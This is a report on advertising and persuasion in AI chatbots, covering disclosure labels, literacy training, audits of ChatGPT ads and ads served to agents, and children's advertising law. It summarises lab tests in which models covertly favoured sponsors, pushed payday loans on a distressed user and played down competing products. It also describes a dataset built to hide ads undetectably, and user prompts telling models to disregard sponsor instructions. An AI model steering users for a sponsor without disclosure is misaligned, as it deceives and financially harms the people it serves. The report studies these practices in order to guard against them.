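This could explain how commercial disclosures lower trust without changing many purchases. *When AI Advertises* (Qin, Lin and Zhang, 2026) found that when users had explicitly asked for a product, attaching an advertising disclosure to it reduced their trust in the AI, because the disclosure made the AI seem less neutral. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes this experiment and uses it as evidence that advertising can make an assistant less useful to people even if its answers stay the same. But lower trust doesn't guarantee a different choice, as the experiment with the flattering chatbot showed for personal advice.

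However, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) reports Farmer and Harding's (2026) finding that making the profit motive explicit can lower what people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, compared with one recommended by a person. This favours the first explanation, that the sponsorship notices revealed too little, over the idea that disclosure can't work in commerce.

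A new version of the e-book experiment could separate these explanations. One group of shoppers would see the usual "Sponsored" labels. Another would see a card stating that the chatbot has instructions to get them to choose the sponsored books and may play down the rest. Both groups would rate several books before choosing one. If the card changed both the ratings and the choices, the problem would probably be the wording of the usual labels. If it changed only the ratings, shoppers would need an easier way to compare books as well as a clearer warning.

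## Training children and adults to recognize persuasion

Someone who has learned to recognize persuasion could do so with any chatbot, even if the company that runs it provides no notice. Schools have tried to teach this skill for advertising since at least the early 1980s, and researchers have recently begun to test similar training for adults who use AI.

### What a lesson on advertising contains

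In spring 2014, teachers in six third-grade classes in Waukegan, Illinois, tried out a course by Michelle Nelson, a professor of advertising. According to the University of Illinois article *Beyond the big ads*, the course covered who makes advertisements and why, which audience they target and what tactics they use. In one exercise, pupils compared the claims on the front of a cereal box with the nutrition label. They also made advertisements, because Nelson thinks children understand the process better by taking part in it.

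The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach in Admongo, an online game it launched in 2010 for children aged 8 to 12. Givens (2020), in *Leveling Up to Literacy*, explains that players learn to ask who is responsible for an advertisement, what it actually claims and what it is meant to make them do. At the end of the game, they create an advertisement for a particular audience.

A chatbot user could ask the same three questions. The second and third would help in the hotel example, but the user couldn't answer the first from the conversation alone.

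### Learning more without wanting less

The early programmes focused on how children understand commercials. Feshbach and colleagues (1982) trained two age groups of primary school children to be more discriminating about television advertising. Donohue, Henke and Meyer (1983) tested how teaching units affected children's ideas about the motives and intent behind commercials.

Later studies confirm that children can learn this material quickly. Before Nelson's course, at most a third of the pupils understood advertising's selling intent, its target audience or its tactics. A few hours of lessons roughly doubled their awareness in key areas. Four other classes took the tests without the lessons, as a comparison. With only ten classes, an unusually good teacher could account for some of the difference. *The effects of an advertising-based intervention on critical thinking and media literacy*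 (Stanley and Lawson, 2020) found that lessons improved 50 third and fourth graders' knowledge of advertising and their ability to judge and write arguments.

The trial of Admongo was much larger, and 791 children completed its test. Those who had played the game answered 79 percent of the 25 questions correctly, compared with 69 percent of those who hadn't. After Givens adjusted for family background, the difference was about 9 percentage points, or roughly two questions. However, 81 percent of the children assigned to the game dropped out before finishing the test, compared with 37 percent of the others. Children who stick with an educational game may also do better on tests, and adjusting for family background can't remove that difference.

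The trial didn't measure whether the children wanted advertised products any less. The commission hoped Admongo would teach them to get useful information from advertisements and make smarter purchases. It had not designed the program to make them resist advertising.

De Jans, Hudders and Cauberghe (2017), in *Advertising literacy training*, taught children aged 7 to 8 and 10 to 11 about product placement, then showed some of them an example immediately and others a week later. The lesson improved understanding in both age groups, and the improvement lasted at least a week. But understanding affected children's requests for the product only among those who didn't much like advertising in general. This fits the earlier evidence that knowledge protects children only when they also have some reason to resist.

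Rozendaal and Figner's 2020 trial of Ad Masters, a school programme meant to help children cope with advertising, had the longest follow-up. They assigned whole schools, with a total of 704 children aged 7 to 12, to the programme or a control group. Children in the programme understood advertising tactics better, both immediately afterwards and three months later. This improvement had no detectable link with their use of coping strategies or their susceptibility to advertising, and the programme had no other effects. Children who were more motivated and able to use coping strategies used them more, whether or not they had taken part in the programme.

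Ad Masters seems to have improved the condition for resistance that schools find easiest to teach. The trial may have missed a small benefit because it assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils.

Media Detective, a two-week course on alcohol and tobacco advertising, seems to have changed what children wanted. In a trial with about 700 pupils in third to fifth grade, those who took the course became less interested in related products than pupils on a waiting list, with the clearest effect among boys. Pupils who took the course also reported less interest in drinking or smoking in the future. Most children have already heard good reasons not to smoke, which may help them use what they learn about the advertising. But they also know which answer adults hope to hear, and this may have affected what they reported.

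Training may work better with a reminder. De Pauw tested this with the sponsored YouTube video of the vlogger and her salty snack. A lesson followed by priming, which brings a subject to mind indirectly, activated children's advertising literacy more effectively than an explicit warning did.

### Adults who play the part of a model

Fan and colleagues developed a similar lesson for adults. Their hotel experiment was part of a test of LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants first predict how a text continues, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. Next they answer questions by imitating examples. Finally, they choose the better of two acceptable answers, as models do when developers train them on human preferences. A running score shows how well the "model" is learning.

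In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then chatted with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one was the hotel chatbot. The researchers counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel.

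The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent, which doesn't mean that 42 percent fewer people gave in. Odds compare the number of people who were persuaded with the number who weren't. Among people who had watched the video and then met the chatbot that wanted money for no cause, 32.4 percent agreed to pay. The odds were therefore

0.324 / 0.676 ≈ 0.48,

or 48 payers for every 100 people who refused. Lowering these odds by 42 percent gives about 28 payers for every 100 who refused, which is 22 percent of everyone. In this example, the tutorial would reduce the share of payers by about 10 percentage points, or roughly a third. The calculation is only an illustration, because the 42 percent is an estimate for all three chatbots together.

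The true effect could also be much smaller. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 means no effect. This means that between 14 and 32.2 percent of trained people would pay, and the upper figure is almost exactly the share without training. The result is barely significant (p = 0.045) and might not have been if a few people had decided differently.

It is also unclear which part of the tutorial helped. People who had taken it rated their own AI literacy higher, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the tutorial (from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale) as after the video (from 4.91 to 4.54), so distrust doesn't explain the difference either.

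The most likely explanation is that LLMimic taught participants about persuasion as well as about AI. They saw examples of manipulation, produced persuasive messages about losing weight, and learned how models use emotion and personal details to persuade people. Knowing how a model is trained may have added nothing beyond these lessons. To find out, researchers would have to give a third group only the material on persuasion.

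Participants also used the chatbot after the tutorial with only a questionnaire in between. The tutorial may therefore have acted as a long forewarning that brought persuasion to mind when they needed it. If so, its effect could disappear once they started thinking about something else.

### Recognizing persuasion without feeling able to resist

Researchers at the University of Würzburg tested two online training modules about voice assistants such as Alexa, each lasting about 25 minutes (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*). Thirty-six students took the first module, which explained why people respond to machines as if they were human. Thirty-four students took the second, which covered the features that make assistants seem human and ways to resist persuasion. In one exercise,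 students looked for tactics in case studies and devised ways to cope with them. An assistant might praise users and ask them questions to keep them talking, which makes them more likely to disclose personal information.

After each module, students were more aware that assistants might try to persuade them or sell to them. On a five-point scale, awareness rose from 2.75 to 3.21 with the first module and from 2.98 to 3.73 with the second. But students didn't feel better able to resist. After the first module, they were less confident that they could avoid being influenced (3.42 before, 3.00 after). After the second, they were more confident that they could recognize persuasion, but their confidence in resisting it stayed at 3.29.

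Lower confidence may be a sensible response to learning how persuasion works, and it may protect people if it makes them check what an assistant recommends. But Markus and colleagues measured only what students reported about themselves immediately before and after the training. They had no control group, and students who answer the same questions before and after a lesson can guess fairly easily which answers should change.

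### Practising on weakened persuasion

Markus and colleagues suggest that people need practice to get better at resisting persuasion. One way to provide it comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. Much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ, inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of persuasion. They realize they are vulnerable and prepare counterarguments before they meet the full-strength version.

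Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes that AI users start with tasks where a mistake does little harm, discover that some of the AI's answers were flattering or misleading, and then move on to tasks with higher stakes. He argues that a student who has been fooled by a made-up reference will resist being misled better than one who has only heard that AI produces them. He has seen students in his own courses go from enthusiasm through frustration to more selective trust, but he calls these observations informal and says the application of inoculation theory to AI is untested.

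The support he cites comes mainly from research on misinformation. In one field experiment, researchers used YouTube's advertising slots to show 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million users, at roughly five cents a view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, but the children's trials suggest that people who recognize persuasion don't necessarily resist it.

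Inoculation against misleading posts may not prepare people for chatbots, because it usually covers particular arguments or techniques, such as scapegoating. The bookselling chatbots relied heavily on faint praise for the books they weren't promoting. A learner who had practised on false claims and emotional language might see nothing wrong with that, so training would have to include examples of this tactic too.

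Inoculation trials could also test how long the effects of training last, which neither LLMimic nor the Würzburg modules did. Researchers could let a chatbot steer people towards a book, reveal how it did so, and invite them back a month later to choose a hotel with another chatbot that tries to steer them. A control group would have the same first conversation but get no explanation. If the people who got the explanation resisted the second chatbot better, without being reminded of the first, they would have learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

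The courses may not last either. The Federal Trade Commission took Admongo offline in 2019 because it ran on Flash software, which was being phased out. A lesson about chatbots could become outdated just as quickly if it teaches people to spot the traits of particular models.

### Whether training breeds general distrust

A person who rejects every recommendation avoids manipulation but also misses good advice. LLMimic provides some evidence on this problem because one of its chatbots asked for charity donations and another had no honest purpose.

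Trained participants were less likely to give in to each of the three chatbots, including the one that asked for donations. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish legitimate from manipulative persuasion, but they see signs of discernment in how much people paid. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave the charity an average of $71.81, compared with $62.45 in the control group, and gave the malicious chatbot an average of $43.18, compared with $60.82.

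These averages deserve little weight. Nobody paid real money, and only a third of the control participants who interacted with the malicious chatbot, probably fewer than 20 people, agreed to pay. The tutorial may also have changed who agreed to pay, so the people who agreed in the two groups may not be comparable.

Fan and colleagues also found that trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained participants did (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7). The chatbot had hidden instructions to promote one hotel and often appealed to scarcity. Fan and colleagues treat hotel recommendation as ethical persuasion and the higher rating as encouraging, but it may mean that training made people less discerning.

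A short warning may protect people while causing less distrust. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Beforehand, some read a paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced persuasion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 59 percent), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points more among people who read the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

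The warning worked even though it didn't name the position the chatbot would argue for. In the second experiment, some participants also learned that position, which made no significant difference. The comparison is too imprecise to show that specific warnings are no better, but it suggests that a few general sentences can help if they explain that a chatbot may have a motive.

However, stable trust in AI doesn't prove that people became more discerning, because someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a sound argument in the conversation that follows. Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning on persuasion that would benefit people, and they recommend doing so. This gap is concerning because the warning about political bias made Americans resist a truthful economic correction.

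A better test would give trained and untrained people both good and bad recommendations and score them on telling the two apart. In a hotel-booking test, the chatbot would promote the best room to half the participants and an overpriced one to the rest. If the training taught discernment, trained participants would book the overpriced room less often than untrained participants but book the best room just as often.

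### Whether users should have to protect themselves

Another objection is that training makes users responsible for a problem that companies create. The history of advertising lessons partly supports this. *Commercial Media Literacy* (Eagle, 2007) examines programmes funded by the advertising industry, including one from a Canadian organization whose members included Coca-Cola and McDonald's. Parts of the industry openly acknowledged that they wanted to prevent restrictions on advertising. The programmes did not have to set measurable goals or publish their results, and Eagle found little solid evidence of lasting effects. She still welcomed the lessons because governments and regulators had done little.

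Public bodies can end up in a similar position. The Federal Trade Commission tried to restrict television advertising to children in 1978 and failed. Three decades later it released a game to teach children how to recognize and understand advertising.

There is a strong case that lessons can't be enough for young children. The American Psychological Association asked a task force to recommend, among other things, how psychologists could help schools teach media literacy. In the *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*, Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) went further and called for restrictions on advertising to children too young to recognize its persuasive intent. They considered such advertising inherently unfair because children under seven or eight tend to accept its claims as accurate and unbiased.

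Adults have the necessary concept, so the same argument doesn't apply to them directly. But training takes time and attention, which many adults use chatbots to save. Four-fifths of the children assigned to Admongo dropped out even though their families were paid to take part, and adults would have less reason to finish a voluntary tutorial. Those who finished might well be the people who were already suspicious.

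Training makes the most sense where rules are unlikely to be followed. A company that sells hotel rooms can be required to disclose its chatbot's purpose, but a fraudster who uses a chatbot to solicit money will ignore the requirement. The person talking to the fraudster's chatbot won't be told its purpose and may have only their own judgement to rely on.

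## Audits of advertising in AI products

In the experiments, researchers instructed chatbots to persuade people. Advertising in commercial AI products in 2026 is mostly milder. It usually consists of a labeled box near an answer, and the company promises that advertisers will not influence the answer.

### Where advertisements appear

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* compares the positions that companies had published for six AI products by May 2026.

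| Product | Advertising | Separation from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads on the Free and Go plans | Labelled, below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads chosen using the whole conversation | Below the answer, with an introduction |
| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads | Above, below or, in some countries, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed, but chats may influence ads on Meta's other platforms | Ads appear elsewhere |
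| Perplexity | Product listings, which advertisers can't buy | No ads |
| Claude | None, and a promise of no sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placement | No ads |

Whether Google will put ads in its Gemini app is less settled. According to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, Google insisted in January that it had no current plans to do so, but Search Engine Land reported in spring that the company had not ruled it out. Such positions can change quickly. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling".

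Copilot introduces its ads with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which explains how the ad relates to the conversation. This may help users understand why they are seeing the ad, but it could also make the ad read like more of Copilot's advice.

OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026 and began it in the United States on February 9. Advertisers describe suitable conversations in plain language, rather than choosing exact keywords, and set a maximum bid. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click. An auction then ranks the ads by relevance as well as price. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants across several messages.

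It is less clear how much of a user's history affects which ads appear. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, quotes OpenAI's February statement that past chats help determine them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that past chats don't. The two accounts may describe different settings, or OpenAI may have changed the system.

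In June, OpenAI replaced the label "Sponsored" with "Ad", according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). The new label is plainer, but neither makes clear that the ad is meant to persuade. That matters little while the ad stays in its own box. The separation is weaker if users choose "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss an ad, because the assistant itself then talks about the advertised product.

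OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* rules out ads in accounts whose users say they are under 18 or whom the company predicts to be under 18. The rule depends on correct predictions, and a ten-year-old using a parent's account would presumably still see the ads.

### What outsiders found in ChatGPT

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on ChatGPT. The underlying study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, appeared in August and has a fourth author, Ro Encarnación. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and mostly promoted companies rather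 than particular products.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. That sounds negligible, but over a difference of $50,000 it becomes

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or 64 percent lower odds. Rounding matters here, since a true figure anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985 would give a reduction of 53 to 72 percent. The study can't explain the pattern, which could come from advertisers' targeting, the conversations themselves or some other feature of the system. It found no significant difference by race, but the sample was too small to settle that question.

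SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing tools, tested 50,000 commercial prompts in 20 categories. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that ads appeared on 25 to 30 percent of them, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. The academic audit, by contrast, found fewer than three ads per 100 conversations. The rates probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of questions, and perhaps also because the ad programme grew between them.

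Some ads were poorly targeted. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* classifies about one ad in seven as unrelated to the prompt. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that a question about newspaper subscriptions brought up an ad for an electricity provider. Poor targeting makes advertising easier to recognize, and users will lose that clue as targeting improves.

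SE Ranking also found that in 96 percent of placements, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This fits OpenAI's promise that advertisers don't influence answers, but it is weak evidence because an answer can favor a sponsor without citing it. The bookselling chatbots steered people partly by describing the other books without enthusiasm. A citation isn't evidence of bias either, because an advertiser may be a good source. A better test would compare answers to the same questions before and after a company starts advertising.

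OpenAI's rules on sensitive subjects are also hard to check from outside. The company bans ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. SE Ranking found ads on 28.7 percent of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.6 percent in Google's AI Mode. These ads don't necessarily break the rules, because a commercial question about healthcare may reveal nothing about the user's health. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the rules changed four times between March and August, so an audit can become outdated within months.

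### Advertisements served to AI agents

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using other software, may read an advertisement before any person does. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel. The agent sends a request to a travel service, which returns a list headed by a hotel that paid for its placement. The agent's model uses the list to write a recommendation. If the list labels that hotel "Sponsored", the user sees the label only if the model includes it in the recommendation.

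*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common advertising is among public services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call external tools. The researchers examined 101,363 open servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57 percent). The advertising included links that earn the server's operator a commission. When the researchers queried the servers, 226 of the servers returned ads.

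That small share of servers may account for a larger share of use, since one popular shopping service could handle more requests than thousands of obscure servers. The researchers did not measure traffic, and they couldn't test services that require a login.

The ads that they found told the agent very little:

- Only 9.3 percent carried an explicit sponsored label.
- Thirty percent named the advertiser.
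- Only 5.5 percent explained why the server had selected the ad.
- About 42 percent had none of the five kinds of disclosure that the researchers looked for.
- Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination.

The servers nonetheless adapted the ads to the request. Pouryousef and colleagues measured the overlap between two responses as the number of ads they shared divided by the number of distinct ads across both. Repeating a question gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and changing only the question's purpose, for example by adding an intention to buy, lowered it by 0.40. The amount of disclosure from each tool stayed the same.

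Many of these links may not have made the recommendations worse, because an operator can attach a commission link to a hotel that the server would have listed anyway. The researchers could confirm only 197 ads, on nine servers, as sponsored items that the operators had added. But earlier experiments they cite found that agents are less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored", which gives operators a reason to leave the label out.

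Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the disclosure to each item as separate data, so that the user's app could display it even if the model leaves it out of its answer. An operator could still omit the data. The study examined only what reached the agent, so how often users see a label remains unknown.

### Whether models favour a sponsor

Laboratory tests provide the most direct evidence of what models would do for a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test mentioned earlier, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight. Each model acted as a travel-booking assistant whose operator had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another, on a comparable schedule, at $500 to $700.

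*Just Ask for a Table* repeats the test with ten open-weight models and two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47 percent of trials on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge classified the answers. When two other judges classified the open-weight models' answers, the averages were 65 and 71 percent.

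The user's wealth affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations far more than the operator's commission did. The model recommended the expensive flight to users with $500 in 10 to 15 percent of trials, and to users with $200,000 in about 90 percent. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent made almost no difference, so the models were not simply maximizing the sponsor's income. Its recommendations seem to have depended on whether the user could afford to overpay, which gives some protection, but only to poor users.

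In a second test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book it. GPT-4o brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, and in most of those cases it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

In a third test, chatbots instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, replied to a user in financial distress. All 200 replies from the OpenAI models counted as promotion, as did 958 of 1,000 from the other models. However, the software counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the model was warning against one. The researchers read 30 replies and concluded that such errors affected fewer than 2 percent. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because a sample of that size could easily contain no errors even if the true rate were 5 percent. The figures still suggest that these models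 rarely ignored the instruction.

These tests show what a company could get such models to do with a few sentences of instructions, but they are not evidence that OpenAI or anyone else gives its public chatbot instructions like these. The models in the replication are weaker than the best ones available now, which may behave differently.

### Asking for a comparison

The replication also tested four short additions to the user's message. The table gives, for each addition, the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

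| Addition to the user's message | Ten public models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

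The paper's title credits the table, but the most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations from the public models. The experiment did not test a request for a table without that instruction. It therefore supports giving the chatbot a clear rule for choosing, but it does not show how much a neutral table adds.

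A rule is easy to write for two flights with similar schedules but harder for five hotels, where the user may care about noise and location as well as price. The flight test also put both options and their prices in the user's message. A travel chatbot usually finds the options itself, so it could leave a good hotel out of the table or omit the favoured hotel's drawbacks. The user would have to check a few entries on another site.

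Even so, this defence has an advantage over most of the lessons and labels that researchers have tested, because it doesn't require the user to notice persuasion. Someone who habitually asks every shopping assistant for prices and drawbacks gets some protection from a sponsor they never suspect. The habit is less likely to help people in financial distress, who may see no alternative to compare, and the researchers did not try these people's requests in that test.

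### Hiding advertisements in answers, and finding them

Researchers are also developing ways to put ads inside AI answers. *NaiAD* (2026) presents a dataset for this purpose. Its instructions for generating good and bad examples require the highest-quality ads to be "virtually undetectable" and to leave the user drawn to the product. A model trained to imitate the good examples would learn to remove the cues that help people recognize advertising.

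In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a more open design. The chatbot first writes an answer without ads. Advertisers bid on broad subjects such as hotels, and software estimates how well each subject fits each gap between sentences. If a hotel chain values a hotel-related placement at $2 and a gap has a 90 percent chance of fitting that subject, the placement is worth about $1.80 to the chain. The system then inserts a ready-made ad without changing the surrounding sentences, so it can label exactly what the advertiser paid for. Even this design may be unpopular, since two of the 48 people in the researchers' survey (4.2 percent) considered ads in AI answers acceptable.

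If companies hid ads in their AI products' answers, ordinary ad blockers would be of little use because they mostly recognize web addresses and page code. A detector would have to work from the wording. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several kinds of detector on 44,727 answers to learn which patterns of words tend to accompany an ad. Most of the answers came unaltered from AI search products such as Copilot and Perplexity, but language models had inserted ads into about 14,000. Some of the detectors only classify the whole answer, while others mark the words that belong to the ad.

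The researchers then imitated advertisers trying to escape detection. They rewrote the test ads in new styles, which were overt or covert and appealed to reason or emotion. In other tests, they changed the language model that wrote the ads, or both the model and the style. Detectors that located the ad's exact words remained largely reliable. Simpler detectors, which would run more easily on a phone or laptop, performed badly on the changed ads.

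Good results in such a test don't guarantee a useful product, because nearly a third of the test answers contained ads. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of ads and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean answers. In the test collection, about 95 percent of its warnings would be correct. If only one answer in 100 contained a hidden ad, the share would be

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 32 percent.

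Two warnings in three would then be false, and users might learn to ignore them.

These detectors are also designed to detect inserted promotion, so they would probably miss a chatbot that made the other four hotels sound dull. Software that analyzes only the text can't identify who paid any better than the user can.

### What critics fear

Critics worry less about the ad box below the answer than about what may come later. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that advertising gives the developer a second customer with more money than the user, and that the developer will start to serve that customer instead. Battelle points out that OpenAI has reserved the right to add new ad formats. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that labels on the ads don't help users find out whether the company has also biased the answers.

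There is no good evidence that this has happened in ChatGPT, and users' suspicions are unreliable. Gizmodo's *Disgruntled ChatGPT Users Think Ads Have Rolled Out* describes people who complained in December 2025 about ads for the retailer Target. ChatGPT had no ads then, and they had seen shopping links that looked like ads. The fear is still reasonable, because many models in the laboratory tests favoured a sponsor when told to.

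*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* offers a way to define the influence that critics have in mind:

influence = chance of a recommendation with the commercial arrangement − chance without it

If a chatbot recommended the Westin in 60 percent of conversations with the advertising arrangement and 25 percent without it, the arrangement's influence would be 35 percentage points. This measure would capture both open promotion and faint praise for competitors, as long as they changed the recommendation.

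Outsiders can't properly compare an AI product's answers with and without the company's commercial arrangements, because they can't switch those arrangements off. They could compare ChatGPT's answers on the free plan with those on a paid plan without ads, but the plans may use different models, and a bias from training could affect both. OpenAI could run the comparison itself, using the same model with and without information about advertisers, and let independent auditors check the results.

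## Rules that protect people who do not notice persuasion

Labels, warnings and lessons help only people who notice, understand and apply them. A rule that limits the advertising itself can also protect people who don't realize that someone is trying to persuade them. Lawmakers have mostly written such rules for children, because a warning doesn't help a five-year-old who has no concept of persuasive intent.

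### The American ban that failed

In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed three restrictions on television advertising. The first would ban all commercials shown to audiences with many children too young to understand that commercials are meant to sell (initially, those under eight). The second would ban commercials for the foods that did most damage to teeth when many of the viewers were aged 8 to 11. The third would make advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages to balance their commercials. According to Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, the two age groups were treated differently because older children know that a commercial is selling something but can't weigh a sweet now against tooth decay later.

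Westen ran the proceeding for the commission, which can act only against deceptive or unfair practices. Under its precedents, leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, as when an actor in a white coat makes viewers think doctors recommend a product. Westen's team reasoned that children who didn't know someone was advertising to them were also missing an important fact. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, objected that the commission had relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, instead of the stricter and better established standard of deception.

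The affected industries raised $16 million to fight the proposal, equal to a quarter of the commission's budget. A newspaper editorial warned that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny", a phrase that Pertschuk, the commission's chairman, later quoted in *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981). Congress briefly shut the agency down by letting its funding lapse, and barred it from using unfairness as the basis for the rule. The commission dropped the proposal in 1981.

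Its staff still concluded that children aged six and under can't understand or evaluate the persuasive message of advertising. They also concluded that giving these children more information wouldn't help, for the same reason. That left a ban, but young children watched television alongside everyone else. Beales, in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, describes what the staff found when they tried different thresholds:

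- If the ban applied only where young children made up at least 30 percent of the audience, it would cover one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*.
- At 20 percent, it would cover 24 network programmes, mostly on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13 percent of their viewing. Up to 80 percent of the audience would be older people who didn't need the protection.

Beales, a later head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, was arguing against a new ban on food advertising, while Westen still wanted protection for young children. They agree about these practical problems but disagree about how much they mattered. Beales thinks the public saw the proposal as gross overreach, and Westen thinks it failed mainly for political reasons.

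Nobody can measure what the ban would have done, because it never took effect. Beales points out that the share of American children with no cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26 to 55 percent over the next two decades without it. But better dental care and fluoridated water could have produced that improvement even if advertising was doing harm.

A chatbot usually has one user at a time, so the problem of mixed audiences mostly disappears. A company could switch off promotion for a six-year-old without changing anything for the child's parents, but it would have to know which of them was typing.

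### Keeping commercials apart from programmes

Other American rules allow advertising to children but control its form. In 1974 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded that children were more trusting than adults and couldn't distinguish conceptually between programmes and advertising. The FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000) sets out the resulting rules. Broadcasters must put a separator of at least five seconds between a children's programme and the commercials, with a message such as "and now a word from our sponsor". A programme's characters or presenter may not sell products during the programme or directly before or after it, a practice called host-selling. If a programme based on a toy carries commercials for that toy, the whole programme counts as advertising time.

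The separator works only if the child understands it. In a 1979 experiment, Palmer and McDowell found that separators did not help young children pick out commercials. The rule against host-selling depends less on the child's understanding because it removes a source of confusion. Kunkel's cereal experiment supports this rule, since commercials were harder to spot when they shared characters with the program.

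Congress also limited the amount of advertising. Since the Children's Television Act of 1990, programmes for children aged 12 and under may carry at most 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The FCC had repealed similar guidelines in 1984, and advertising in children's programmes then increased. This suggests that the guidelines had limited it, although the increase may have had other causes.

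These rules cover broadcast and cable television. Campbell, a legal scholar, found that many videos on YouTube Kids, an app for children aged five and under, would have broken the rules if shown on television. Examples included videos of people unwrapping toys and whole channels run by brands.

### Quebec and Sweden

Quebec has banned most commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. Whether an advertisement is aimed at children depends on the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where it appears. The test therefore doesn't rely only on young children's share of the audience, an approach the American staff couldn't make work. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban in 1989 after a toy company challenged it. The court accepted that the evidence was strongest for children aged six and under, but held that the legislature could protect older children too.

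Quebec also provides some of the best evidence that a ban changes behaviour. English-speaking children there watched more American television than French-speaking children did, and the ban didn't cover it. Goldberg (1990) found that in Montreal the English-speaking children recognized more toys and had more children's cereals at home. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their parents' shopping habits.

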